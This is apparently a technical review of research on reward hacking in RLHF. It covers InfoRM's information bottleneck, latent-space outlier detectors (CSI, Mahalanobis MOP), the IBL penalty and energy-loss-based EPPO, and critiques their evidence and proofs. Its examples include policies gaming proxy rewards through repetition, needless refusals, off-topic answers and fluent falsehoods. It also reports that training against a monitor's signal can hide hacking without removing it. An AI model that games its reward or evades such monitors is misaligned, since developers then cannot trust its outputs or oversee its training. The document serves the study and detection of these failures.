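A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every text carries no information and adds no penalty. If the encoder outputs a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or 0.818 nats. The loss multiplies this penalty by β, so a β of 0.1 adds 0.082 to the loss.

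This penalty applies to both answers in a pair, so using the dimension adds about 0.16 to the loss per pair. Going from random guesses to perfect predictions would lower the first part of the loss by 0.693. At β = 0.1, that reduction could offset the penalty for at most about four such dimensions out of 128, which makes the bottleneck very tight.

The February version used a β of 0.0001 and a code of three vectors with 128 numbers each. With that β, the penalty would have totaled only 0.06 per pair even if all 384 numbers had carried as much information as the dimension in the example. The bottleneck hardly constrained the model, yet the team still reported large improvements. Some of the benefit may therefore come from other changes, such as the noise in the code or the extra network that computes the score. Training the same architecture with β at zero would help to separate these explanations,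 but the final paper lists only settings of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

### Gold scores in simulation

The simulation follows the design of Gao and colleagues. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an open family of language models, and the proxy reward models were Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The gold model was built on Vicuna-7B, a chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA models. The basic training data came from AlpacaFarm: 10,000 example answers for the SFT model, 20,000 comparisons for the gold model, and 20,000 further prompts for PPO. The SFT model wrote two answers to each prompt in the comparison set, and the gold model labelled the pairs to train the proxies. In a second version of the data, the team flipped 25% of those labels.

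PPO against an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter proxy reward model led to overoptimization, and flipped labels made training much less stable. With InfoRM, the proxy and gold scores both rose throughout training, with or without the flipped labels. Larger InfoRM proxies did better, and switching from an ordinary proxy to InfoRM raised the final gold score more than enlarging the ordinary proxy did.

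Then the team ran PPO on prompts from Flan, a collection of language tasks unlike the AlpacaFarm instructions. InfoRM's final gold score was fairly stable, while the ordinary reward model's dropped sharply. The February version reported improvements for InfoRM of about 50% without flipped labels and 40% with them, and a drop of about 7% on Flan, compared with 20% to 25% for the baselines. The final version omits these percentages. They were hard to interpret because adding a constant to every gold score would change them without changing any preference.

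Miao and colleagues also compared InfoRM with an ordinary proxy reward model under a range of KL penalties, using the data with flipped labels. Raising the penalty's weight up to 0.001 made the policy trained with the ordinary proxy more stable. Higher weights held back its improvement and lowered its final gold score. InfoRM did better at every weight they tried. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with a single baseline, where a poorly chosen penalty could explain the gap.

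The simulation tested only random label flips, though. These make every feature look less reliable than it is, and a model that keeps little information should be good at ignoring them. The simulation did not include a group of annotators who prefer long answers, which would make length look more reliable than it is.

Readers also can't tell how much the curves would vary if the team repeated the training. In the conference paper's checklist, Miao and colleagues say they used the same random seed throughout "to eliminate randomness" and could not afford repeat runs. A fixed seed makes a run repeatable, but it doesn't show whether another seed would have given the same result, and PPO runs can differ a good deal.

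### GPT-4 compares the answers

For a more realistic test, the team started from Vicuna-7B and trained reward models on the human comparisons in HH-RLHF. A separate experiment used Reddit posts and their summaries. GPT-4 compared the finished policies' answers, with each pair presented in both orders to cancel out any preference for the answer shown first. The unfamiliar prompts in this test came from AlpacaFarm, which none of the reward models had trained on.

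Two of the rival methods use several reward models. An ensemble combines their average score with a term for how much they disagree, while weight averaging (WARM) merges the parameters of several fine-tuned models into one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM's policy won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Opponent | HH-RLHF, helpful | HH-RLHF, harmless | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
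|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 57.0 – 16.0 | 57.1 – 16.6 | 48.9 – 20.2 | 73.1 – 9.5 |
| Ordinary reward model | 54.5 – 12.0 | 54.2 – 13.3 | 45.1 – 23.5 | 70.4 – 11.6 |
| Ordinary, with KL penalty | 49.0 – 19.5 | 44.3 – 11.4 | 38.5 – 26.3 | 68.6 – 9.8 |
| Ensemble | 43.1 – 23.8 | 49.3 – 15.9 | 37.3 – 24.9 | 61.4 – 10.5 |
| Weight averaging | 41.1 – 25.5 | 49.3 – 12.2 | 30.3 – 29.2 | 63.1 – 18.3 |

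InfoRM won all 20 comparisons, but it nearly tied with weight averaging on AlpacaFarm. Even with 1,000 prompts, the standard error of that gap would be about 2.4 points, more than twice the gap. The near-tie matters because InfoRM's main claimed advantage is handling unfamiliar text, which AlpacaFarm tests. InfoRM's lead over all five opponents was smallest there.

Weight averaging with InfoRM models beat ordinary weight averaging by 37.9% to 21.1% on AlpacaFarm and by 67.9% to 7.9% on the harmlessness prompts. The bottleneck therefore seems to provide a benefit that averaging does not.

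The first two rows also show how weak the ordinary policy was. If a tie counts as half a win, InfoRM scored 70.5% against the SFT model on the helpfulness prompts and 71.3% against the ordinary PPO policy. PPO with an ordinary reward model and no KL penalty had therefore improved the SFT model little, if at all, much as in Fudan's experiment with Alpaca. But InfoRM's 70.5% against the SFT model is much higher than the 54.2% that Fudan's human judges gave PoE, so InfoRM's advantage can't come only from avoiding damage. The two figures come from different models and judges, so they don't show which method is better.

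Tuning the baselines changed InfoRM's margins considerably. On the harmlessness prompts, InfoRM won between 54% and 67% of comparisons against the ordinary policy, depending on that policy's learning rate. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 helped the ordinary policy most. With a weight of 0.05, which had worked best in Fudan's PPO study, the ordinary policy lost to InfoRM on the helpfulness prompts by 59.9% to 11.4%, slightly worse than with no penalty. The main table uses the best setting for each baseline.

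InfoRM beat the ordinary policy on AlpacaFarm by 66.7% to 11.1% in the February version and by 45.1% to 23.5% in the final one. The team had also switched to a newer Vicuna model by the final version, so better tuning may explain only part of the difference.

No human judges took part, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's judgments depended on the wording of the instructions. They did not correct the win rates for length, but InfoRM's answers were shorter on average than the ordinary policy's, so any bias toward long answers would have favored the ordinary policy.

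### Shorter answers and fewer refusals

In an appendix, the team compares the average length of each policy's answers to twelve sets of prompts at successive points in PPO training. The InfoRM policy's answers were significantly shorter than those from the policy trained with an ordinary reward model. Miao and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck filtered out length bias, reasoning that people value detail rather than length itself.

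The shorter answers are good evidence that the policy behaves better, but weaker evidence about the reward model. When asked whether imported Japanese or Korean cars hold more value than others, the ordinary policy refused, then repeated for paragraphs that the user should "reach out for help and support". Answers like this would greatly raise the average length, and they could come from a reward model that overrates refusals or soothing phrases, even if it doesn't reward length itself.

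The choice of baseline also makes the difference look larger. The length curves compare InfoRM with the ordinary reward model without a KL penalty, and in the car example the policy trained with the penalty simply answered the question. Fudan's PoE tests had kept a KL penalty in both arms. InfoRM's answers were also not always short when every policy behaved normally. In an example about comforting a friend whose dog has died, its answer is the longest of the four printed.

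A direct test would measure how the reward model's scores respond to length. Fudan reported the correlation between the two, and Zhao and colleagues later split accuracy by whether people had preferred the longer answer. The InfoRM paper gives overall accuracy instead:

| Test set | Ordinary reward model | InfoRM |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpful | 73.62% | 73.72% |
| HH-RLHF, harmless | 72.26% | 72.65% |
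| AlpacaEval | 65.38% | 66.63% |
| TruthfulQA | 40.63% | 46.87% |

The bottleneck made no real difference on the first two test sets, which resemble the training data. A model can therefore discard a lot of information without losing accuracy, but accuracy on these sets is a poor measure of bias, because preferring longer responses also helps to predict the labels in HH-RLHF. The six-point gain on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, is the best evidence in the table that InfoRM relies on something more general. The gain on AlpacaEval is much smaller.

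### What a bottleneck can remove

InfoRM's loss has no term for length, refusals or any other specific bias. It favors features that carry a lot of information about the label for each nat they take up, whether or not people would endorse them as reasons. Training can therefore keep a spurious feature that predicts the labels well and discard a good feature that predicts them poorly.

A simplified case shows roughly where the line falls. Suppose one answer in every pair has some feature, such as being the longer of the two, and people prefer that answer in a share p of pairs. If the code has nothing else to go on, recording the feature lowers the loss only when

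(2p − 1)² > β

The left side is the most information about the label that one nat of information about the feature can provide, and β is the penalty per nat. At β = 0.1, the bottleneck keeps a feature only if it predicts the preferred answer in more than 66% of pairs. Length did so in 58% of the rm-static pairs, so the bottleneck would remove it. At β = 0.01, the threshold falls to 55% and length would stay. The calculation ignores the overlap between real features, but it is consistent with the team's finding that 0.1 worked best. At that setting, the bottleneck would also remove a real virtue that predicted the preferred answer in 58% of pairs.

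When features do overlap, whether the bottleneck drops length depends largely on why length predicts the label. People may prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer. In that case, once the code records detail, length adds no information about the label but still takes up nats, so the bottleneck drops it. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of this kind. The label depends entirely on one true feature, and a spurious feature is an imperfect copy of it. The most compact code that makes no errors contains only the true feature.

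But annotators may also have picked some answers because they were long. Length then helps predict the labels beyond what quality can, so training favors keeping it in the bottleneck. Ahuja and colleagues prove a result for linear models that distinguishes these two cases. Under certain conditions on the data, a bottleneck is enough for good performance in new settings if the true features contain all the information the input holds about the label, but it can fail if they contain only part of it.

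In their counterexample, the label depends on a combination of two true features, with some random errors, and a spurious feature copies the label with fewer errors. With error rates of 25% and 10%, for example, the two true features together take two bits to record and predict the label 75% of the time, while the spurious feature takes one bit and predicts it 90% of the time. A bottleneck will therefore keep the spurious feature and discard the true ones.

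To prevent this, Ahuja and colleagues also require the same predictor to be the best one in several environments, such as datasets collected under different conditions. InfoRM does not require this and trains on one pool of comparisons. Using InfoRM to address length bias also goes beyond some of the earlier theory. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) points out that one earlier analysis covers only spurious features that are independent of the true ones, and length is clearly not independent of detail.

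According to a theorem from the InfoRM paper, a code that retains less information about the text has a smaller gap between its average loss on training examples and on new ones. The theorem assumes that the new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. PPO breaks this assumption because the policy's answers keep shifting toward whatever the reward model scores highly.

Miao and colleagues would probably reply that length in real data is mostly a by-product of detail, as their appendix suggests, and that a method that needs no list of biases can handle ones nobody has thought of. The drop in needless refusals supports the second point. Their loss also penalizes the amount of information in the code and not the difficulty of extracting it, so length gains nothing there from being easy to detect, an advantage they do not mention. Length may still have an advantage in practice,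 because networks often learn easy features first and the team trained its reward models for only one pass through the data.

HH-RLHF may well contain both kinds of length effect, and Fudan's causal diagram allowed for both. Accuracy figures split by length, for several values of β, would show how much of each InfoRM removes. The limitations that the team lists are mostly practical. It tested nothing larger than 7 billion parameters, and its method for spotting hacked answers as outliers among the codes reacts with some delay. The team developed this method further in a 2025 journal version. Other researchers have since retested InfoRM, and *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* applies the bottleneck idea in a method aimed at specific biases.

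## 2024 to 2025: Detecting hacked answers as outliers in the reward model

InfoRM compresses each answer into a short code before scoring it, which gives the answer a position in the reward model's latent space. In the 2024 paper, Miao and colleagues used these positions to look for hacked answers. They passed two sets of answers through InfoRM, one from the SFT model and one from a policy trained with PPO against an ordinary reward model. They then plotted the codes with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane while keeping close neighbours together. Most of the answers that GPT-4 had labelled as hacked lay well outside the cluster of SFT answers. A policy trained against InfoRM produced far fewer of these outliers.

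A real training run has no gold score to show when the policy starts getting worse. If outliers reliably indicated hacking, developers could monitor the codes instead and stop training when outliers began to appear. The evidence for this link depends heavily on GPT-4's labels.

### How GPT-4 labels an answer as hacked

The team showed GPT-4 a prompt, one answer and descriptions of three kinds of hacking: severe repetition, needless refusal on safety grounds, and straying far from the question. GPT-4 had to reply "Yes", "No" or "Invalid". *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), the extended journal version of the InfoRM paper, includes some typical cases. In one, a policy asked what soil suits a cactus gave a sensible answer, wished the user luck and then began an unrequested guide to moving a succulent outdoors.

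A failure like that is easy to notice. The list has no entry for invented facts, flattery or heavy formatting, so GPT-4 would probably label a fluent but false answer as normal. Fudan's team had found this kind of error in its own reward model, which scored a false biography of the gymnast Zou Kai above an accurate one. If answers with unlisted kinds of hacking lie among the SFT answers, neither GPT-4 nor the plots will reveal them.

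The group checked GPT-4's labels in a separate paper, *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which studies energy loss as a possible sign of hacking inside the policy. Two annotators labelled 200 answers to AlpacaFarm prompts, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 97.5%. The annotators worked from the group's descriptions of hacking, so the result shows that GPT-4 applies those descriptions much as people do, but the descriptions may not cover every kind of hacking. Agreement can also be high because hacked answers are rare. The paper doesn't give the number of hacked answers, but if it were only 10 of the 200, labelling every answer as normal would be right 95% of the time.

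GPT-4 had trouble recognizing hacked summaries from a simple instruction, so the team labelled the summaries using InfoRM's latent space instead. These labels matched the human annotators' on 95% of 200 summaries. This is the most direct evidence for the detector because it compares the latent space with human judgement, without GPT-4, although the same problem with rare cases applies.

### The Cluster Separation Index

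To turn the plots into a number, the 2024 paper proposed the Cluster Separation Index (CSI). The calculation starts with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points lying close together and doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance. DBSCAN sorts the codes of the policy's answers into clusters C₁ to Cₙ. For each cluster, the team then finds the centroid, or average position, and measures the straight-line distance d_i from there to the nearest SFT answer. The index weights each distance by the number of answers in the cluster, |C_i|, and adds them up:

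CSI = Σ |C_i| d_i

Suppose 900 of a policy's answers form a cluster whose centroid is 0.5 from the nearest SFT answer, and another 100 form a cluster whose centroid is 10 away. The CSI is 900 × 0.5 + 100 × 10, or 1,450. If all 1,000 answers were in the first cluster, it would be 500.

On helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF, the CSI of the policy trained against the ordinary reward model jumped between training steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. It remained much lower with InfoRM. Miao and colleagues repeated the measurement on sixteen sets of prompts, and the jumps coincided with outliers appearing each time. This confirms that the index detects the outliers visible in the plots, but it is weaker evidence that the index detects hacking, because the index is a measure of outliers. A stronger test would count how many hacked answers the method misses and how many normal ones it flags, but neither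 the 2024 paper nor the journal version reports those rates.

One weakness of the formula is that it adds up answers, so using twice as many prompts roughly doubles the result for the same policy. The distance also depends on a single SFT answer, so one odd SFT answer near a hacked cluster can bring it close to zero. DBSCAN leaves isolated points out of every cluster, and the usual Python version gives all of them the same label. Because the published pseudocode loops over every label, it would average these scattered outliers into one centroid, which could land in the middle of the SFT answers and add almost nothing to the index.

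An appendix turns the CSI into a rule for stopping training. At each check, the rule compares the latest change in CSI with the average of all earlier changes:

ε_t = |CSI_t − CSI_(t−1)| / (average of the earlier changes)

Training stops if the ratio exceeds 10, a threshold the team chose from experience. If earlier changes averaged 50, for example, a change of more than 500 would end the run. The rule is suited to sudden jumps like the one at steps 600 to 700 but would respond slowly to steady growth. A CSI that doubled at every check would not trigger it until the eleventh check, when the index would be about 2,000 times its starting value. The monitoring also requires generating answers to test prompts during training.

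### From clusters to a statistical test

The journal version, from October 2025, measures each answer separately with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the SFT answers vary in each direction:

D(s) = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

Here s is the answer's code, μ is the average code of the SFT answers, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, D² is the sum of the squared distances from the average in each dimension, measured in standard deviations. For example, an answer that is two standard deviations off in one dimension, one off in another and average in the rest has a D² of 2² + 1² = 5.

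Small movements therefore count heavily in directions where SFT answers hardly differ. On Llama2-7B with AlpacaFarm prompts, the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked answers from the others, while the groups overlapped heavily under straight-line distance. This casts some doubt on the CSI, which uses straight-line distance, although it applies it to clusters rather than single answers.

If the SFT codes follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the code has dimensions. An answer's p-value is then the probability that an SFT answer would lie at least as far out. Miao and colleagues count an answer as an outlier if its p-value is below 0.01, and call the share of outliers the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP). A policy identical to the SFT model would have a MOP of about 1%. A p-value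 of 0.01 means only that the SFT model would rarely produce a code so far out, not that the answer has a 99% chance of being hacked.

For a code with 128 dimensions, the expected squared distance of an SFT answer is 128, and the 1% cutoff is about 168. The square roots are 11.3 and 13.0, so an answer counts as an outlier if it is at least about 15% further from the average than a typical SFT answer. These figures are illustrative, because the team remaps the codes before applying the test and does not give the resulting number of dimensions. The mapping keeps neighbouring answers together and makes hacked answers stand out more, so part of the separation may come from the mapping.

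InfoRM's training gives some reason to expect roughly Gaussian codes, since its loss pulls them toward a standard Gaussian. But the team also makes the codes fit this assumption better by dropping the SFT answers that lie furthest out. Later answers may not fit it as well. A legitimate answer of a kind the SFT model rarely writes could count as hacked because the filter removed the earlier examples.

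The opposite error can occur when answers come in distinct kinds. Suppose 5% of the SFT model's answers are refusals, which form a cluster far from the other answers along one direction. These refusals increase the variance in that direction, so being a refusal adds at most 0.95/0.05, or 19, to an answer's squared distance. With 128 dimensions, a typical refusal then has a squared distance of about 146, well below the cutoff of 168. A policy that learned to refuse every request would therefore have a low MOP, because the test checks each answer separately and doesn't measure how often each kind occurs.

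The team tested Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on fifteen sets of prompts, ranging from ordinary instructions to safety tests and questions with false premises. In all 60 combinations, the answers GPT-4 labelled as hacked had much larger distances than the normal ones. With the ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low early in training, which suggests that false alarms were uncommon, and then rose sharply. However, the 60 combinations probably come from only four training runs, because the same policies answered all fifteen sets of prompts.

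The team also used MOP to help choose InfoRM's β. MOP rose late in training when β was below 0.1, but not when it was 0.1 or above. Win rates, which GPT-4 judged separately, were highest at 0.1. MOP can therefore help identify a bottleneck that is too loose (β too low), but not one that is too tight, since that also keeps MOP low.

In another experiment on Llama2-7B, the team trained a policy against the ordinary reward model and stopped when MOP indicated reward hacking. The policy's win rate improved substantially and exceeded that of a policy trained with a KL penalty. This is good evidence that MOP detects hacking early enough to be useful. But Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping, so a comparison between MOP and a simpler stopping rule, such as a fixed limit on KL divergence, would be informative.

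### Subtracting the distance from the reward

If outliers are usually hacked, training can discourage them directly. Information Bottleneck Latent regularization (IBL) subtracts the Mahalanobis distance from the reward, so the policy maximizes

E ( r(x, y) − γ D(x, y) )

where D(x, y) is the distance of answer y's code from the SFT average and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The best value in the team's tests was 0.1. In the example with 128 dimensions, a typical SFT answer then loses 1.13 points of reward and an answer at the outlier cutoff loses 1.30. An exploit that adds 0.8 to the reward still pays unless it moves the answer's code more than 8 units further out.

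Miao and colleagues contrast IBL with the KL penalty, which depends on the probability of each token. Under IBL, a policy can reword an answer freely as long as the answer's code stays close to the SFT average. The IBL formula scores each answer separately, although they describe it as a constraint on the distribution of answers. If the policy narrows to one typical answer per prompt, IBL therefore adds no extra penalty, whereas a KL penalty discourages that collapse.

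The theoretical argument for IBL is based on pessimism, which means trusting only the lowest reward that the data allow. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the code, and the comparisons limit how far the true weights can be from the estimated weights ŵ. The lowest plausible reward for an answer with code s is then

ŵ·s − c √( sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s )

where the constant c depends on how uncertain the weights are. The second term is large for codes in directions that the training data covered poorly. Measuring from the SFT average instead of zero turns it into the IBL penalty.

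The paper calls the two approaches equivalent, but this requires strong assumptions. The proof assumes that the decoder is a weighted sum, but InfoRM's decoder is a neural network. It also assumes that the compared answers came from the SFT model's distribution, but the team took its comparisons from HH-RLHF and trained its SFT models on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The argument still supports penalizing an unusual answer that may be good, because the reward model has seen too few similar answers to judge it.

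### Results on four models

GPT-4 compared the trained policies on HH-RLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, on AlpacaFarm, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety prompts. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses, and the rest are ties. "KL" means an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty.

| Base model | InfoRM against KL, harmlessness | InfoRM + IBL against KL, harmlessness | InfoRM + IBL against InfoRM, harmlessness | InfoRM + IBL against InfoRM, AlpacaFarm |
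|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 34.9 – 28.4 | 42.8 – 16.1 | 39.2 – 16.3 | 28.6 – 27.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.1 – 27.3 | 42.1 – 18.8 | 43.6 – 17.9 | 25.7 – 21.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6 – 32.9 | 45.2 – 20.2 | 42.0 – 20.3 | 30.7 – 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7 – 37.8 | 33.9 – 27.1 | 34.8 – 19.6 | 34.2 – 21.0 |

On its own, InfoRM lost to the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty in four of 16 comparisons, so the paper's claim that InfoRM consistently outperforms existing reward models holds only if that baseline is excluded. The losses were on both safety sets with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, and the loss with Qwen on harmlessness prompts was clear. The team acknowledges that InfoRM leaves some hacking on such prompts. Adding IBL turned all four losses into wins.

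IBL helped much less where InfoRM had already removed the obvious hacking. The one-point difference on AlpacaFarm with Llama2-7B is effectively a tie. The team also tried an easier mix during PPO, with two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt. InfoRM with IBL beat InfoRM alone on this mix by only 26.3% to 24.0% on helpfulness and 28.5% to 19.8% on harmlessness. InfoRM's results against the other methods on this mix are within 0.2 points of those in the 2024 paper, so the original experiments apparently used the easier mix too.

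The fairest test of IBL compares it with a KL penalty when both policies train against InfoRM. IBL won on all four prompt sets with all four models, by 34 to 46 points on helpfulness but only 4 to 6 on harmlessness. The KL penalty may have been too strong for the helpfulness prompts. On those prompts, with Llama3-8B, InfoRM beat the ordinary policy by 63.1% to 12.1% when that policy had a KL penalty, but by only 40.5% to 20.1% when it had none. The team chose the penalty's weight by hand, and a weight that prevents hacking on safety prompts may prevent useful changes elsewhere. IBL seems to handle this trade-off better, but its advantage could be much smaller over a KL penalty tuned for helpfulness.

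In tests on Llama2-7B, answers were also shorter with IBL than with InfoRM alone. This is weak evidence that IBL removes length bias, because any penalty for moving away from the SFT model tends to keep answers from growing longer, whether or not the extra words are useful.

The journal version also extends the tests of the reward model's accuracy. With every base model, InfoRM was 0.4 to 6.2 points more accurate than the ordinary reward model on all four benchmarks outside HH-RLHF. The gain on TruthfulQA, which was large in the 2024 paper, was smaller with the newer base models: 2.5 points with Mistral-7B, 1.4 with Llama3-8B and 0.6 with Qwen2.5-7B. With Mistral and Qwen, InfoRM was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model on HH-RLHF.

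### When distance means hacking

RLHF is meant to change the model's answers, so an answer can be far from the SFT model's without being hacked. The detector could flag moderate improvements along many dimensions just as it flags a few extreme exploits. With 128 dimensions, moving every answer by 0.56 standard deviations in each one would add 40 to the expected squared distance and put about half the answers past the cutoff. In the group's experiments, the policy's normal answers stayed close to the SFT model's, so useful changes were evidently small. They may be larger for a policy that learns something new, such as working through problems step by step.

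The detector also needs InfoRM's latent space. When Miao and colleagues plotted similar answers in an ordinary reward model's latent space, the points were more scattered and many outliers were not hacked. They attribute the difference to InfoRM's bottleneck, which makes the codes more compact. Developers can still use InfoRM to monitor a policy trained against another reward model, as the group does, but they have to train InfoRM first.

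InfoRM can also miss exploits by a policy trained against another reward model, because that policy can exploit features that InfoRM discards. Such exploits may not change InfoRM's latent code at all. A policy trained against InfoRM itself can raise its reward only by changing the code, since InfoRM computes the score from the code alone, though the changed code may still fall within the SFT cloud.

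This matters because, in both 2025 papers, the group compares its methods with reward model ensembles and weight averaging by looking for outliers in InfoRM's latent space. The researchers cite a limited budget and the detector's close agreement with GPT-4 as reasons. In the journal version, this comparison especially favours IBL, because IBL trains the policy to reduce the distance that defines an outlier. Win rates are a better basis for comparison, and InfoRM with IBL also beat the ensembles and weight averaging on those. But the win rates are not fully independent of the hacking labels, because the same version of GPT-4 identified the hacked answers and judged the AlpacaFarm comparisons.

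All these results for CSI, MOP and IBL come from the group that designed them. A different detector, from *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), also sorts samples into clusters and relies on a language model to interpret them. The language model looks at 16 representative samples from each cluster and chooses the good cluster. The paper reports the share of samples in each cluster that are not hacked, a more direct measure of success than a plot. The cluster the language model chose consistently had the higher share, with little variation across four random starts. The samples formed roughly two clusters at training step 10, and a third had appeared by step 25, so a detector set up early in training may need updating as the policy changes.

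## 2025: Energy loss in the policy's last layer as a sign of hacking

Monitoring with InfoRM requires a second model. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (January 2025, later presented at ICML 2025), Miao and colleagues instead looked for a sign of hacking in the hidden states that the policy already computes as it writes. They proposed energy loss, a single number from the policy's last layer, and a version of PPO that penalizes changes in it.

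### A number from the last layer

A language model represents each token as a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer changes that list before passing it on. Miao and colleagues call the L1 norm of a hidden state its energy. The L1 norm is the sum of the numbers with their minus signs removed. The energy loss of a layer is the energy that goes in minus the energy that comes out:

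ΔE = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁

The team averages the energy loss over all tokens in an answer. Suppose a hidden state has only four numbers, enters the last layer as (2, −1, 3, −2) and leaves as (1, −2, 1, −1). The norms are 8 and 5, so the energy loss is 3. If the same input leaves as (1, −1, 0.5, −0.5) after RLHF, the output norm is 3 and the energy loss rises to 5.

The paper claims that energy loss in the last layer rises gradually during reinforcement learning and rises excessively in hacked answers. The team trained Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B on dialogue and on summarization, and energy loss rose in all eight combinations of model and task. Most of the rise came from a smaller output norm, as in the example. Normal answers from the trained policies usually had higher energy loss than the SFT model's answers, and hacked answers had even higher energy loss.

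GPT-4 labelled which dialogue answers were hacked, and InfoRM did the same for summaries, so the result on summaries shows mainly that two of the group's own detectors agree. The paper sets no cutoff for excessive energy loss, though the group's later outlier test has a fixed one. The paper also doesn't report how many hacked answers an energy-loss cutoff would catch or how many normal ones it would flag.

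The team also measured each model's energy loss on its own answers, which change during training along with the model, so a difference in energy loss could come from either. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) avoids this problem by running every checkpoint of a policy on the same fixed answers, so that any change in the hidden states comes from the model. A similar check here would be to have the SFT model read the hacked answers. If its energy loss were just as high, the high energy loss would come from the text, and a developer might detect the hacking more easily by looking at the text itself.

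Among all the layers of Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, energy loss rose most clearly and consistently in the last layer. Earlier layers sometimes changed similarly, but the pattern varied with the model and the data. Miao and colleagues suggest that the last layer is more reliable because it is closest to the output and holds richer information about meaning.

### The theorem about relevance

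To explain the link with hacking, Miao and colleagues argue that hacked answers depend less on the prompt. If a policy tells everyone to seek help and support, its answer reveals little about what the user asked. The mutual information I(X; Y) between the prompt X and the answer Y measures this dependence, and the paper's main theorem gives an upper bound on it:

I(X; Y) ≤ E[ (ΔE + α)² ] / (2σ²) + log √(2πσ²)

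Here α is the average output norm minus the average input norm, and σ is any positive constant (not the logistic function). When ΔE is below −α, a rise in energy loss shrinks the squared term and lowers the bound. The authors conclude that rising energy loss suppresses relevance. Above −α, a further rise increases the bound, and they leave open what happens to relevance there.

That threshold is a bigger problem than the paper acknowledges, because −α is the average energy loss. Hacked answers have an unusually high loss, so they tend to lie above the average, where the relation reverses. Fixing the threshold at the SFT model's average wouldn't help, since hacked answers would exceed it by even more.

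The bound also doesn't change when energy loss rises by the same amount for every answer. The average of (ΔE + α)² is the variance of the energy loss, which measures how much it differs between answers. If three answers have energy losses of 2, 4 and 6, the variance is 2.67. If training adds 10 to each, the average rises from 4 to 14, but the variance stays 2.67. So the paper's first observation, that energy loss rises gradually during training, implies nothing about the bound.

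Even if the upper bound did fall, the answers would not necessarily be less relevant to the prompt. The bound could drop from 50 nats to 40 while the true mutual information between prompt and answer stayed at 10.

The theorem also can't be right as stated. If a layer's output norm is always exactly 3 below its input norm, its energy loss never varies, so the squared term is zero. With σ at 0.1, the upper bound on mutual information is then −1.38 nats, but mutual information can't be negative. One faulty step in the proof replaces the average input norm with each prompt's own input norm. The authors justify this by Jensen's inequality, but the step can fail when input and output norms rise and fall together, as they are likely to do because a layer computes its output from its input. Another step wrongly assumes that a probability density can't exceed 1.

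An appendix gives a second bound, which uses the average squared output norm in place of the squared term. This bound does fall when the output norm shrinks, but it is derived by loosening a tighter bound based on the variance of the output norm. If three norms of 8, 10 and 12 each shrink by 5, the average square falls from 102.7 to 27.7, while the variance stays at 2.67. The tighter bound therefore stays the same, and the fall in the looser one adds no information about relevance.

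### Measuring relevance directly

The paper's experiment on relevance is better evidence than its theorem. The team used a measure called contextual dependency strength, which compares how well a model predicts an answer with and without the prompt:

( PPL(y) − PPL(y | x) ) / PPL(y)

PPL is perplexity. If an answer has a perplexity of 20 on its own and 8 after the prompt, its dependency strength is 0.6. The perplexity of a stock refusal might fall only from 10 to 9, for a dependency strength of 0.1. On three models, answers with excessive energy loss tended to have low dependency strength.

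The association is believable, but it is partly built into the definition of hacking. Two of the three criteria GPT-4 used to identify hacking were straying from the question and refusing needlessly, and answers that do either tend to fit many prompts. Other exploits stay on topic. The false biography of Zou Kai, for instance, depends heavily on the prompt, so its relevance could look normal and, on this theory, so could its energy loss. Miao and colleagues describe relevance as one aspect of hacking and don't claim that it covers everything.

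### EPPO subtracts the change from the reward

Energy loss-aware PPO (EPPO) turns the sign into a penalty. Before training, the team computes the SFT model's energy loss on each prompt and stores it. During training, the reward for an answer becomes

r(x, y) − η | ΔE_SFT(x) − ΔE_policy(x) |

where η sets the strength of the penalty. On Llama3-8B, the best values were 35 for dialogue and 25 for summaries. With η at 35, an exploit that adds 0.8 to the reward stops paying once it shifts the energy loss by more than 0.023.

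Because its penalty uses an absolute value, EPPO also penalizes a fall in energy loss. The authors consider this harmless because the loss always rose in their runs. They argue, as the group later did for IBL, that the penalty leaves the policy freer to reword its answers than a KL penalty does. This is plausible because EPPO constrains only one number per answer.

The same freedom could let the policy keep hacking without changing its energy loss. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found with Qwen3-4B that penalizing an internal signal during training can change the signal without removing the hacking. The EPPO paper has some evidence that its method reduced the hacking itself, because GPT-4 labelled far fewer of the EPPO policies' answers as hacked and InfoRM's latent space contained fewer outliers. Neither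 check uses energy loss, though GPT-4 looked only for the three listed kinds of hacking.

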